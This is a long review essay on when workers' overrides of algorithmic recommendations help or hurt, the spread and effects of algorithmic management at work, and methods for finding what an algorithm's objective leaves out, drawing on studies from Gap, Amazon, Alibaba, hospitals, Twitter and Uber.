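Ordinary records make it hard to tell which, because people choose which recommendations to override. Suppose a shop manager overrides the sales forecast only when roadworks block the car park. Forecasts for those weeks would have been poor anyway, so the weeks with overrides look worse than the rest even if every override improved the forecast. Researchers can avoid this problem by allowing overrides in some randomly chosen cases and blocking them in others. If they have only records, they need another way to work out what would have happened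 without the override.

### Supermarket orders on quiet days

Many supermarkets use software that advises each store what to order and when. *Ordering behavior in retail stores and implications for automated replenishment* (van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues, 2007) compared this advice with what managers ordered, using data on 19,417 combinations of product and store from five branches of one chain. Managers consistently brought orders forward from peak days to quieter ones. Their changes depended on factors such as shelf space, how uncertain demand was, and the size of a case relative to the product's average sales.

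The system was designed to minimise cost, but it ignored the work of handling stock inside the store. Suppose it orders 300 cases for Friday, when staff have time to shelve only 200. A manager moves 100 cases of tinned food to Wednesday. If holding a case costs 5 pence a day, the change adds £10 to inventory costs. But if each case takes two minutes to shelve, it also saves 200 minutes of overtime, worth £50 at £15 an hour. The system would count only the £10. Van Donselaar and colleagues report that managers also allowed for the extra sales from keeping shelves full, which the system ignored too.

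The researchers then wrote a rule that imitated the managers. It spread the handling work more evenly than the managers had, with about the same average stock. The managers therefore seem to have known which cost was missing, but a formula could apply that knowledge more consistently. However, the study was based on records, so the managers' motives were inferred from their order patterns, and a manager who is short of staff also has a personal reason to avoid a heavy Friday workload.

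*The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) reports a field experiment in which store managers put off orders that the system recommended and rushed to order when it recommended nothing. The paper suggests that behavioural biases are to blame, whereas the other study treats changes in order timing as a use of local knowledge. Both may be right about their own stores. Inventory figures alone can't show which explanation is right, since moving an order to a quiet day may increase stock and still save money.

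### Delivery drivers and the fastest route

In 2021 Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a competition to predict the routes of experienced delivery drivers, who often depart from the computed plan. Entrants received 6,112 routes that Amazon's drivers had followed in five American metropolitan areas in 2018, and had to predict the order of stops on another 3,072 (Merchán, Arora and colleagues, *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge*, 2022). The organisers wanted routes that reflected drivers' tacit knowledge of what is convenient, efficient and safe.

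In *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* (2021), the winning team of Cook, Held and Helsgaun compared drivers' routes with the fastest possible ones. They used 1,107 routes that Amazon had rated highly and on which every delivery succeeded. The drivers' routes averaged 12,250 seconds of travel, 12.9% more than the 10,853 seconds of the fastest possible routes. The difference was about 23 minutes in a working day of roughly eight hours.

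Those 23 minutes are a poor measure of either waste or local knowledge. Nobody drove the fastest routes, and the travel times are estimates. A driver who finishes one side of a street before crossing may add a minute to the estimated travel time but save two by not having to park again. The drivers also started from routes that Amazon proposed, as Cook and colleagues point out, and the way a warehouse sorts parcels and loads vans may restrict the order of stops. Some of the departure from the fastest route may therefore have been Amazon's choice.

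A reanalysis of the same data makes this more likely. Amazon divides each delivery area into zones. *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (2026) finds that drivers tend to finish one group of related zones before starting the next. Predictions based on distance alone scored 0.0633 on the competition's measure of error, where zero is a perfect match. Learning a weight for travel between each pair of zones lowered this to 0.0571, and adding two rules about groups of zones lowered it to 0.0533. Without these rules, the predicted routes crossed between the larger groups 24% to 32% more often than the drivers' actual routes did.

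But Amazon drew the zones, so a driver who follows them may be following the company's plan. The rules also capture only habits that recur across thousands of routes. A driver's knowledge that one building's gate stays locked until ten affects only a few routes and is easily lost in the averages.

The competition also had its own proxy objective, which was similarity to what good drivers had done. Amazon's route ratings considered drivers' experience, customer satisfaction and productivity, but a program that copies highly rated routes also copies any bad habits in them. *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024) objects that the competition left out the total cost of the route, and proposes weighing cost against drivers' preferences. That seems sensible, since a planner could then see how many minutes a preference adds and ask the drivers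 why.

### When overrides cost money or time

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, tested overrides at a retailer of car spare parts, where the merchants who decide what to stock could override a data-driven tool. Their overrides lowered profits overall but raised them for growth-stage products, whose sales are still increasing. A plausible reason is that a new part has little sales history for the tool to use, while a merchant may know which recent car models will soon need it. Merchants have less to add for an old part because the tool already has years of data.

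*Discretionary Task Ordering* (Ibanez, Clark and Staats, 2018) used records of 2.4 million diagnoses and found that radiologists lost time when they chose the order of their own work. Each doctor had a queue of scans in a prescribed order but could depart from it. Doctors tended to read similar scans together, or to read first the ones they expected to finish fastest.

Doctors may reorder their scans on days when they are already behind, so simply comparing doctors who reordered with doctors who didn't would be misleading. But scans were assigned to doctors' queues at random, so whether a queue contained, say, two similar scans was partly luck. *Discretionary Task Ordering* uses this luck to separate the effect of reordering from the doctor's reasons for it.

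Both habits slowed the doctors down, especially reading the shortest scans first. Doctors got faster when similar scans happened to arrive together, but searching the queue for similar scans took more time than the repetition saved. It may therefore be better to have the software group the scans. Experienced doctors reordered their work more often and lost less time by it, which suggests that they had learned something about when to do so.

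The study measures success by how quickly doctors complete their work. If a doctor moves a scan forward because a colleague has phoned about a frightened patient, this measure includes the delay to the other scans but not the patient's relief. Such cases are probably too rare to explain the average loss, but the study cannot show whether a hospital should forbid them.

### Predicting when packers will change the box

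At warehouses of the Chinese company Alibaba, software tells packers which box to use and what order to pack the items in. It is designed to fill boxes as fully as possible. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* that packers departed from the software's instructions for 5.8% of packages, which increased packing time.

They distinguish two reasons for these departures. In an *information deviation*, the worker has information the algorithm lacks and finds a better solution. For example, a packer may notice that a coat squashes flat. In a *complexity deviation*, the worker can't or won't carry out the instructions exactly. For example, the items might fit the small box only if each one is turned a particular way, and the packer might try once, fail, and fetch a bigger box.

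Sun and colleagues designed an algorithm that predicts when packers will switch to a larger box and assigns a larger one from the start. In a large field experiment, they randomly assigned orders to the old algorithm or the new one. Among packages for which the new algorithm predicted a switch, the share that packers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

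The old objective counted empty space in the box but left out the effort of packing it. The packers' overrides partly made up for this, but only after a wasted attempt. WashU Olin's *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (2020) reports that the new algorithm may use more box material, but that the savings from fewer delays are larger. This comparison covers the company's costs, and whoever has to dispose of the extra cardboard might judge the trade-off differently.

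### Stable schedules at Gap

*Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial at the clothing retailer Gap that measured effects on workers as well as on the company. Gap's software produced schedules that changed from day to day and week to week. The trial ran in 28 stores around San Francisco and Chicago from November 2015 to August 2016. Nineteen stores adopted new scheduling practices and nine served as controls. Three of the nineteen had helped develop the practices, so the researchers randomly assigned only the other 25 stores. By then, all Gap stores had to publish schedules two weeks ahead and could no longer use on-call shifts, which a store can cancel at a few hours' notice.

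In the nineteen stores, managers tried to standardise shift start and end times and to give each person the same days and times every week. They offered a core group of part-timers a soft guarantee of at least 20 hours a week. Workers could swap shifts through an app without involving a manager. Thirteen stores also received extra staff at times when the researchers expected this to raise sales.

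The software kept producing schedules as before, and managers who applied the new practices usually overrode part or all of them. But Gap managers could edit schedules before the trial, and many did. The experiment therefore tested the effect of giving managers a new aim for their overrides and some extra help. It provides less evidence on whether managers should be free to override schedules at all.

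The first report estimated that median sales rose by 7% and sales per hour of labour by 5%. A later journal article, *Doing Well by Doing Good* (Kesavan, Lambert and colleagues, 2022), estimated that sales rose by 3.3% and labour fell by 1.8%, which together raised productivity by 5.1%. Its 3.3% is the safer figure for sales because the analysis keeps every store in the group the researchers assigned it to, however fully its manager adopted the practices. The lead author is the same Kesavan who found that merchants' overrides cost a spare-parts retailer money.

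Extra staff can't fully explain the result, because total labour went down. But the stores adopted all the practices together, so it's impossible to tell which mattered most. With only 28 stores, a few unusual ones could also affect the result.

Williams, Lambert and colleagues' *Stable Scheduling Study Health Outcomes Report* (2019) found that workers' ratings of their sleep quality improved by 6% to 8%, a result that held up under several statistical models. Stress did not clearly fall across all workers, but it fell by 15% among parents and by 9% among people with a second job. These subgroup results are less reliable, since some may stand out by chance. Only 48% of eligible workers returned a usable survey, although the researchers adjusted for differences between those who responded and those who didn't.

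The trial did not give most workers more hours. In the quarter when schedules were most stable, workers in the nineteen stores averaged 18.3 hours a week, against 19.9 in the control stores, and about half of part-timers in both groups wanted more hours. Workers gained sleep and control over their time but may have lost pay. The store's productivity figure doesn't include that loss, and a fall in labour counts as a gain.

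### Why the scheduling software missed the gain

Retailers typically forecast a store's sales or customer traffic from the same week a year earlier. They convert the forecast into hours of labour, and software assigns those hours to available workers. The calculation accounts for payroll but not for the effect of a particular schedule on sales, which is much harder to measure.

Gap's store managers described several of the missing costs to Williams and colleagues. The software treated workers as interchangeable, but someone who worked regular shifts knew where the stock was and could tell a customer whether the store had a size. When workers had to deal with an unexpected delivery, unfolded clothes piled up and customers couldn't find what they wanted. Managers also spent hours repairing the computer's schedules. One said the job had taken three or four hours and now took an hour and a half.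 Headquarters didn't usually track this time, so it didn't see the saving.

Software that counts only hours also misses the value of experience, because it treats an hour from a veteran the same as an hour from a new recruit. Overall staff turnover didn't change during the trial, but a preliminary analysis found that the people who left the nineteen stores had on average 10.8 months less experience than otherwise expected. The stores were keeping more of their experienced salespeople. Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers’ productivity* adds that workers made more effort and were late less often.

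A forecast based on past sales can also hide the damage that bad schedules do. If customers left last year because nobody was free to help them, sales were lower, so the software forecasts lower sales this year and assigns fewer staff. As with the bus riders who gave up their trips, the loss of these customers makes too little service look like enough.

At Gap, changes in customer traffic explained only 30% of the week-to-week variation in payroll hours, although retailers commonly assume that changing demand makes unstable schedules unavoidable. Store managers blamed much of the rest on headquarters. One store expected 250 boxes and received 11, and another spent 70 hours preparing for an executive visit that never happened. Managers also had a strong reason to keep to the labour budget, because an email to the whole district highlighted in red any store that went over it.

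HuffPost's *Steady Hours Boost Retail Worker Productivity And Sales, Study Finds* reported that Gap had not committed to stable scheduling despite the results. At the end of the trial, the company shortened its required notice from two weeks to ten days. A wider rollout might have required new scheduling software, a cost that the trial largely avoided because managers did the work by hand.

### When discretion adds value

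As in the spare-parts experiment, people add most when the system has little relevant data. In *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a study of forecasts at a large retailer, managers improved forecasts by selectively overriding them when past data were limited or conditions were very uncertain. They made forecasts worse when they were under pressure from other people or had incentives that conflicted with accuracy. *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and colleagues, 2023), a field experiment on about 1,888 retail products, also treats uncertainty as critical to accuracy, as well as how far ahead the forecast extends.

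Discretion also helps when the objective leaves out a cost that local staff can see, such as shelving work on a Friday. That advantage may last only until somebody identifies the cost and finds data on it, after which a formula may handle it better, as van Donselaar and colleagues' rule did. Knowledge that changes daily or concerns a single address is harder to put into a formula. Even then, an override is worthwhile only if its benefit exceeds the effort of deciding, and for the radiologists it usually didn't.

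Most of these studies, however, evaluate overrides by the firm's own metric, such as profit, inventory or speed. Measured by speed, a bus driver who stops at the foot of the icy hill has only caused a delay. A finding that overrides lower profit is good evidence that people are poor at raising profit by overriding, but it doesn't show whether they were protecting something else. The Gap researchers could report a gain in sleep only because they asked about it.

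The choice of metric matters more when a firm uses it to decide which overrides to allow. At the online fashion retailer Zalando, algorithms set most prices and managers can override them. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran two field experiments there to measure how managers' interventions affected commercial performance. A firm could use results like these to block the kinds of override that tend to do badly, while still using what managers know. But if it judges overrides by commercial results alone, it may also block those that managers make for the sake of something it doesn't measure.

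Short experiments can also undervalue the power to override because the worst errors are rare. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca describe pricing algorithms that listed a textbook at $23 million and thousands of products at a penny each, which cost some small vendors up to £100,000. A trial lasting a few weeks would probably include no such error, so its results would reflect the small, routine losses caused by overrides but not the large losses they occasionally prevent.

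Amazon now faces this choice with its warehouse managers, some of whom have been bypassing an algorithm that recommends staffing levels. They complain that it recommends cuts after a brief lull and pulls workers away from urgent areas, according to a Shopifreaks newsletter item, *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs*. One manager asked whether it understood that a tall, heavy man called Henry was better at a certain job than a small woman of 67. That may be local knowledge, or it may be a prejudice about age and sex that Amazon would be right to override. An Amazon planning document calls enforcement "our highest-leverage mechanism". If the company first enforced the recommendations at randomly chosen warehouses, and counted injuries as well as packages, it could learn how often the managers had been right.

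## Surveys and interviews on algorithmic management

Researchers have surveyed tens of thousands of managers and workers to learn how common software like Amazon's staffing algorithm is at other companies and how people fare under it. Their headline figures range from 10% to 90%, mostly because they counted different things.

### Counting firms and counting workers

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) surveyed over 6,000 mid-level managers in six member countries. Its paper *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* counts a firm as a user of algorithmic management if it has at least one of 15 kinds of tool for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers, such as software that allocates shifts, tracks location or analyses the tone of phone calls.

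Two other surveys questioned workers. In the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, employees reported whether a computer program monitored their performance, allocated their tasks or determined their hours. *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), from Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, uses these answers. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, ran the AIM-WORK survey in late 2024 and early 2025. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) analyses its 70,316 phone interviews from all 27 EU countries. The centre's policy brief, *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), gives further figures.

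| Survey | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, United States | Firms with at least one tool | 90% |
| OECD, four European countries | Firms with at least one tool | 79% |
| OECD, Japan | Firms with at least one tool | 40% |
| Eurofound | Employees whose performance a program monitors | 19% |
| Eurofound | Employees whose tasks a program allocates | 18% |
| Eurofound | Employees whose hours a program determines | 10% |
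| Joint Research Centre | Workers whose shifts a system allocates automatically | 24% |
| Joint Research Centre | Workers whose tasks a system allocates automatically | 21% |

A tool can be used in most firms and still affect few workers. Suppose ten firms employ 100 people each, and eight of them use scheduling software for 25 people each. A survey of managers would find that 80% of firms use the software, while a survey of workers would find that it schedules 20% of workers.

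The OECD also uses a very broad definition, and acknowledges that this is why its rates are so high. It counts software that collects data on workers even if nothing processes the data, so an electronic time clock could make a firm a user. The Joint Research Centre classes time clocks as digital monitoring instead, and finds that 37% of EU workers have their hours monitored this way. But the broad definition doesn't explain the American figure, since more than three-quarters of US managers said their firms had ten or more of the 15 tools.

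The two worker surveys give different figures for scheduling, 10% and 24%, although they covered the same countries at about the same time. Eurofound's figure covers only employees, but the wording of the questions probably matters more. A nurse whose ward manager approves a roster drafted by software could reasonably say both that a system allocates her shifts automatically and that no program determines her hours.

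### Better decisions and more strain

Among managers who use the tools, 60% said their decisions had improved, which they attributed to having more information, speed and autonomy. Many also reported more satisfaction with their own jobs, according to the full study, Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). Employees managed by a program, by contrast, reported more demanding work. Eurofound found that they were also more likely to experience job strain, which it defines as demands that exceed resources such as autonomy and support.

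Both can be true, because the surveys asked about different things. For example, software might show a call-centre manager which agents take longest over each call. The manager can then decide more quickly whom to warn, and may well call that a better decision, while the agents have to hurry. If the manager has also come to judge good service by call length, as in value capture, any decision that shortens calls will look like an improvement.

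Nearly two-thirds of the managers who use the tools reported at least one problem with them, so they were less content than one would conclude from the 60% figure alone. The most common problem was unclear accountability for wrong decisions, at 28%. Another 27% said they couldn't easily follow the software's logic, and the same share said it didn't adequately protect workers' physical and mental health. Concern was most common in the United States, where firms use the most tools. Managers can therefore see the strain on workers and still think the tools improve decisions.

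Surveying managers and workers in the same workplaces would make it easier to tell how far the two groups really disagree. The OECD survey includes American and Japanese managers, whereas both worker surveys cover only the EU.

### Which practices go with worse jobs

The worker surveys also seem to contradict each other, and differences between managers and workers can't explain this. In Eurofound's data, job strain is most strongly associated with automated scheduling and performance monitoring, and least with task allocation. Monitoring is also more consistently associated with poorer health and well-being than scheduling or task allocation.

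Eurofound also tested whether the software makes an already strained job worse. Suppose exhaustion averages 30 on a 100-point scale, strain adds 20 points and monitoring adds 4. If the two effects add up, monitored workers in strained jobs should average 54. An average of 57 would mean that monitoring makes strain more exhausting. Eurofound found a small effect of this kind for monitoring, with more exhaustion, more conflict between work and family, and less engagement. It found none for task allocation. Scheduling seemed to soften the effects of strain slightly, but the result was only marginally significant and may be due to chance.

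Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues grouped workers by the combination of systems they work under. "Physical platformisation", which covers 7% of EU workers, combines location tracking with software that gives directions or sets shifts, and is common in transport and mining. About 2% work under every main type of monitoring and algorithmic management. Both groups reported more stress and less autonomy and flexibility. Another 9%, mostly in offices and especially in finance, work under software that tracks their computer use, calls or emails and also rates or ranks them. This "informational" form was not significantly associated with worse working conditions.

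That is hard to reconcile with Eurofound's finding that performance monitoring is the most harmful of the three functions. One explanation is that Eurofound's category includes both bank clerks and warehouse pickers, so the average would look bad even if monitoring harmed pickers a lot and clerks only a little. Or clerks may be harmed too, but have enough autonomy and job security to keep their overall conditions about as good as other people's. The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that monitoring is harmless in offices, though a big difference would probably have shown up in a survey this large.

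Two papers from 2026 use the same AIM-WORK data. Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) examined individual practices and found that algorithmic management as a whole is associated with less autonomy, less freedom to take breaks and more stress. The links were strongest where software directs how people carry out tasks and how fast they work, and they were stronger for workers who faced more practices at once. These findings can be reconciled with Eurofound's mild result for task allocation, because software can allocate a task without directing how it is done. A program that sends a repair technician to the next house leaves the technician to decide how to do the repair, while a headset that tells a picker which shelf to go to, and when, leaves very little to decide.

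The other paper, *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (2026), found the negative associations almost exclusively in central and eastern member states. In western ones, job quality was generally neither better nor worse. The paper attributes the difference to labour market institutions such as employment law and collective bargaining. That is plausible, but countries also differ in their industries, wages and management styles. The explanation would be more convincing if job quality improved within a country after it strengthened its rules.

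### Do worse jobs attract the software?

All these surveys questioned each person once, so they can't show whether the software made jobs worse or employers introduced it in jobs that were already bad. Suppose 60 of 100 warehouse jobs and 20 of 100 office jobs are stressful. Software manages 50 of the warehouse workers and 10 of the office workers, and has no effect on anyone's stress. Among the 60 people it manages, 32 (53%) have stressful jobs, compared with 48 (34%) of the other 140. The software looks harmful only because employers used it mostly in warehouses, where more of the jobs were already stressful.

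Researchers can adjust for occupation and industry, but an unusually demanding employer may both buy monitoring software and understaff every shift. Some of Eurofound's results seem to reflect this kind of difference between workplaces. Employees under algorithmic management reported more of almost every kind of demand, as well as more physical risk and financial insecurity. Software that speeds up work could cause some of that, but such a broad pattern suggests that part of it comes from differences between the jobs themselves.

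Selection can also hide harm. Financial firms monitor their workers heavily, partly because regulations require it, and many jobs in finance are comfortable in other ways. If monitored clerks started out better off than average and monitoring made them worse off, a survey could show no difference between them and unmonitored workers.

Another problem is that the same person reports both the software and the strain. Someone who is already exhausted may be more likely to notice monitoring software. Following workers from before their employer installs the software until well afterwards would reduce most of these problems. The Gap trial, which randomly assigned most of its stores, is better evidence that schedules themselves affect sleep, but it provides little evidence about monitoring.

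### Support and control in Indian gig work

Much of the worry about algorithmic management began with gig work, in which people take jobs through an app. Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* reports that in a survey of online platform workers by Eurofound and the European Labour Authority, three-quarters reported constant time tracking and half reported screen surveillance. Eurofound's *Online platform work in the European Union* explains that the survey used a convenience sample and aimed for 300 to 500 people per country. The percentages may therefore not apply to all platform workers.

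Arunkumar, Nivethitha and colleagues (2025), in *When Algorithms Manage Humans*, surveyed 464 Indian gig workers who delivered food or parcels or drove passengers. They wanted to know whether support from a platform, such as training, fair pay and clear feedback, makes workers feel a lasting mutual commitment, and whether that commitment leads to better work. They also asked how tightly the platform's algorithms controlled each worker, to see whether support works less well under tighter control.

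The study used double machine learning. One model predicts each worker's performance from facts such as age, experience, platform and level of control, and another predicts the worker's sense of commitment from the same facts. The models never train on the workers whose answers they predict. Subtracting the predictions from the actual answers leaves the part that those facts don't explain. If workers who are more committed than predicted also perform better than predicted, the method treats the link as the effect of commitment on performance. This effect can rise and fall with the level of control and doesn't have to follow a straight line. Multiplying it by the effect of support on commitment gives the effect that support has on performance through commitment.

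That effect was 0.088 for the quarter of workers under the least control, 0.041 for the middle half and 0.092 for the quarter under the most. Support's effect on performance was therefore about half as large in the middle as at either end. Workers in the middle didn't necessarily perform worst, since they may have worked well for other reasons. Support's effect on well-being was positive and about the same at every level of control.

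Arunkumar and colleagues call the dip a "murky middle", in which a system restricts workers but its rules are hard to interpret. They suggest that the rules are at least clear under the strictest systems. This may be right, but their questionnaire measured how intense the control was, not how clear it was, so they didn't test the explanation. Workers also rated their own performance. The researchers acknowledge that platforms with moderate control may attract people who cope less well with ambiguity.

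The dip disappeared when they replaced the flexible prediction models with a linear one. They take this as a reason to use flexible models, and their simulations do show that linear models can miss a real curve. But a simulation with a curve built into it can't show that the Indian data contain one. They also calculated that a hidden factor would have to explain at least 14% of the remaining variation in both commitment and performance to make the average effect insignificant. This is reassuring about the average effect but doesn't show whether the dip is real.

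### What Amazon's scanners miss

Surveys can record that a worker is under strain but seldom record what the software got wrong. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) gives much more detail about Amazon's warehouses. Over two years, Cheon read posts in three online communities of warehouse workers and interviewed 16 members, each at a different site, across 12 states.

Amazon's system tracks workers who scan items, such as pickers and packers. It doesn't automatically track those who restock workstations, clear empty containers or train new colleagues. One trainer has to enter a code by hand to explain why the record shows no activity. The system also measures scanned work crudely, counting a popcorn machine and a chocolate bar as one item each.

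The record also contains errors. Scanners log people out without warning, and a broken conveyor belt can lower a worker's score. The worker must then persuade a manager to correct the record. The system once wrongly recorded that a woman had taken an hour's break while she was working. Her managers believed her, but she thought this was because she got on well with them and that others might not be so lucky. Porter's imaginary welfare office had the same problem with favouritism. Managers also have their own figures to keep up, and one worker said that managers sometimes hid hours in the system to make their output per hour look better.

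Some workers didn't know at first how Amazon measured them. One began to wonder only when managers kept telling him how many packages he had handled. A worker who doesn't know how he is measured can't accurately answer a survey question about whether a program monitors his performance, so the European figures may be too low.

Once workers understand the metrics, many find ways to improve their recorded performance. A worker with ten copies of a book scans all ten and then shelves them in one pile, which lowers his recorded average time to scan and stow an item and probably saves real effort too. A picker with a printer on her cart prints the barcodes for shelves and items, then scans them where she stands instead of walking to each location. A picker whose items are too spread out can pass the route to a colleague by logging out for five minutes, which makes the system reassign it. Neighbours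 also cover for each other. When one goes to the toilet, another stows an item at the empty station so that the absence doesn't register as time off task.

A manager looking at the rate can't tell these tricks apart, although one is a better way to shelve books and another leaves a colleague with a longer walk. Cheon and Erickson compare the tricks to the "work games" that the sociologist Michael Burawoy observed in a factory, where workers enjoyed beating their quotas and so produced more for the company. They doubt that Amazon will try hard to stop the tricks, because most of them help keep rates high.

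The numbers also affected people who helped run shifts. One worker said in this role she had to stop thinking of everyone as a person so that she could calculate the rate. She tried to give pickers some variety, but on busy days she forgot and left someone picking for ten hours. This resembles value capture, except that she noticed and disliked it.

The interviewees came from forums where people often discuss problems at work, and none was a manager. Many others refused to talk, most of them citing a confidentiality agreement or tiredness. Sixteen interviews are enough to show that the scanners miss some kinds of work, but not how often workers lose pay or a job because of it.

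### Hospice chaplains and productivity points

In 2022 the *New York Times* reported on similar scoring in jobs that don't involve parcels. Allina Health, a Minneapolis hospital group, introduced strict productivity monitoring in August 2020. Becker's *UnitedHealth Group, Allina Health criticized for digital employee monitoring practices* reports that Allina's hospice chaplains had to estimate each morning how many "productivity points" they would earn, and that the group compared this estimate with a computer-generated score at the end of the day. Chaplains said their job security depended on the points, so they rearranged visits and put points ahead of patients.

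A score like this can distort the work even if it records every visit correctly. In an invented example, each bedside visit earns two points, however long it lasts. A chaplain who sits with one dying patient for two hours earns two points, while one who makes six 20-minute visits in the same time earns twelve. Awarding points by the hour would remove the reason to rush, but it would also reward a chaplain for staying after the patient wanted to sleep.

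Jodi Kantor, who co-wrote the *Times* report, said in Marketplace's *Some employers are using software to remotely monitor worker productivity* (2022), "The problem is that the measurements are wrong." Software that tracks computer activity can miss work done away from the screen, and some employees lose pay as a result. More complete tracking would fix that for someone who takes notes on paper, but it would help the chaplains less, because a complete log of their visits still wouldn't show whether a patient had wanted them to stay longer.

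## Methods for detecting what an objective leaves out

Allina could have asked patients or their families whether the patients wanted its chaplains to stay longer. Asking works when people know what they are missing and can be reached. Other omissions show up only when an analyst compares thousands of records or an observer spends months watching how people use a place.

### Compare a second measure between groups

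An analyst can check a score against a second measure of the same goal, preferably one from different records. The analyst compares the average of the second measure among people with equal scores, across groups for whom the score might work differently. These averages should be about the same if the score tracks the goal equally well for everyone.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined commercial software that American hospitals use to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses. The help is for people with complex health needs, but the software predicts how much each patient's care will cost. The researchers obtained scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital, which automatically put forward anyone who scored above the 97th percentile.

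The software looked fair when judged by cost. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than White patients with the same score (4.8 versus 3.8). With equal numbers of conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients, perhaps because they found it harder to get care or trusted doctors less. An accurate forecast of cost therefore understated Black patients' need, even though the software didn't use race as an input.

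Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same data, each to predict something different. The table shows what share of each total the top 3% of patients accounted for, and how many of those patients were Black:

| What the model predicts | All costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
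| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Of every 1,000 patients who qualify, 141 are Black if the model predicts total cost and 267 if it predicts chronic conditions. Predicting chronic conditions makes the model somewhat less accurate about total cost but almost as accurate about avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays), the costs that the extra help is most likely to reduce.

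The paper also reports a simulation in which the Black share of patients above the cut-off rose further, from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. It used illnesses from the year that the score was supposed to predict, so no hospital could have reproduced the result in advance. The manufacturer confirmed the problem on 3.7 million patients, finding 48,772 more active conditions among Black patients than among White patients with the same scores. Predicting a mixture of health and cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

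Comparing a proxy with a second measure won't reveal what the proxy leaves out if the second measure leaves it out too. A count of chronic conditions includes only those that a doctor has diagnosed, and *Unveiling the hidden burden* reports that about 30% of hypertension and diabetes cases in England go undetected. Suppose two groups average four conditions each, but doctors diagnose 90% of them in one group and 70% in the other. The recorded averages are then 3.6 and 2.8, so the second group looks healthier. Obermeyer and colleagues partly guarded against this by also comparing blood pressure and blood tests, which showed the same pattern, but a hospital has test results only for people who come in.

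The analyst also needs to know which group each person belongs to. The hospital had asked patients their race. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) finds that when analysts have to infer race instead, an audit can hide real disparities or produce false ones.

When a good second measure isn't available for everyone, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, suggest collecting one for a small sample. They also show that a model trained on a proxy can improve when given less information. Using a synthetic version of the hospital data, they trained one model to predict cost from 150 facts about each patient, and another from only the 128 that described current health. The smaller model found more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, whatever the programme's size. Past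 spending helps to predict future spending, but using it to choose between two equally ill patients mostly favours the one with better access to care. However, a designer must already have a theory of how the proxy goes wrong to decide which facts to drop.

### Ask people about what the system chose for them

Asking people whether they like a service overall can miss a lot. Researchers can learn more by mixing items the system chose for a person with items a simpler rule would have chosen, then asking the person about each one without revealing which is which.

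*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) examined whether Twitter, now called X, showed users the tweets they said they wanted. Twitter ranked tweets by how likely a user was to engage with them, for instance by replying or lingering for two minutes. Its own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with this ranking than with the newest tweets first. In February 2023 the researchers collected the top ten tweets from each of 806 users' ranked feeds, along with the ten newest from the accounts each user followed. They shuffled the tweets and asked users, for each one, whether they wanted to see others like it.

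Milli and colleagues found that users rated tweets in the ranked feed slightly higher overall than those in the newest-first feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. When the researchers analysed political tweets separately, they found that users rated those in the ranked feed 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the newest-first feed. The ranked political tweets were also much angrier. If the researchers had reported only the overall rating, they would have recorded a small success and missed the lower ratings for political tweets.

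The researchers also simulated a feed made up of the tweets each user had rated highest. Its tweets were less angry and less partisan than those chosen by Twitter's ranking. But most of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. People's stated preferences are therefore a proxy too, and may leave out what matters to others. When they broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of the less hostile one, attacks on the other side became much less common.

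The simulation had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, and the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. A more basic weakness is that surveys of users miss people who have left, in this case anyone who had already quit Twitter because of the anger. A questionnaire handed out on the bus would likewise miss the 20 people who no longer ride it.

### Pool the records of the people affected

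One driver's records can't show whether a bad month was bad luck. If many drivers obtain and combine their records, they can look for a pattern and calculate the figures that matter to them instead of the ones the company reports.

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit of Uber in Britain by Oxford researchers and Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers. The audit combined the records of 258 drivers, covering over 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Uber typically supplied each driver's data as 40 to 45 separate files, and the researchers had to match payments to trips by their times. They showed early charts to 15 drivers, who helped choose what to measure.

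Waiting time was one of the drivers' main concerns. Uber pays them for driving to a pickup and for carrying a passenger, but not for waiting, and it leaves waiting out of its definition of working time. By that definition, drivers earned an average of £29.46 an hour from 2020 to 2024, compared with £15.98 when waiting is included. Both figures are before fuel, insurance and maintenance.

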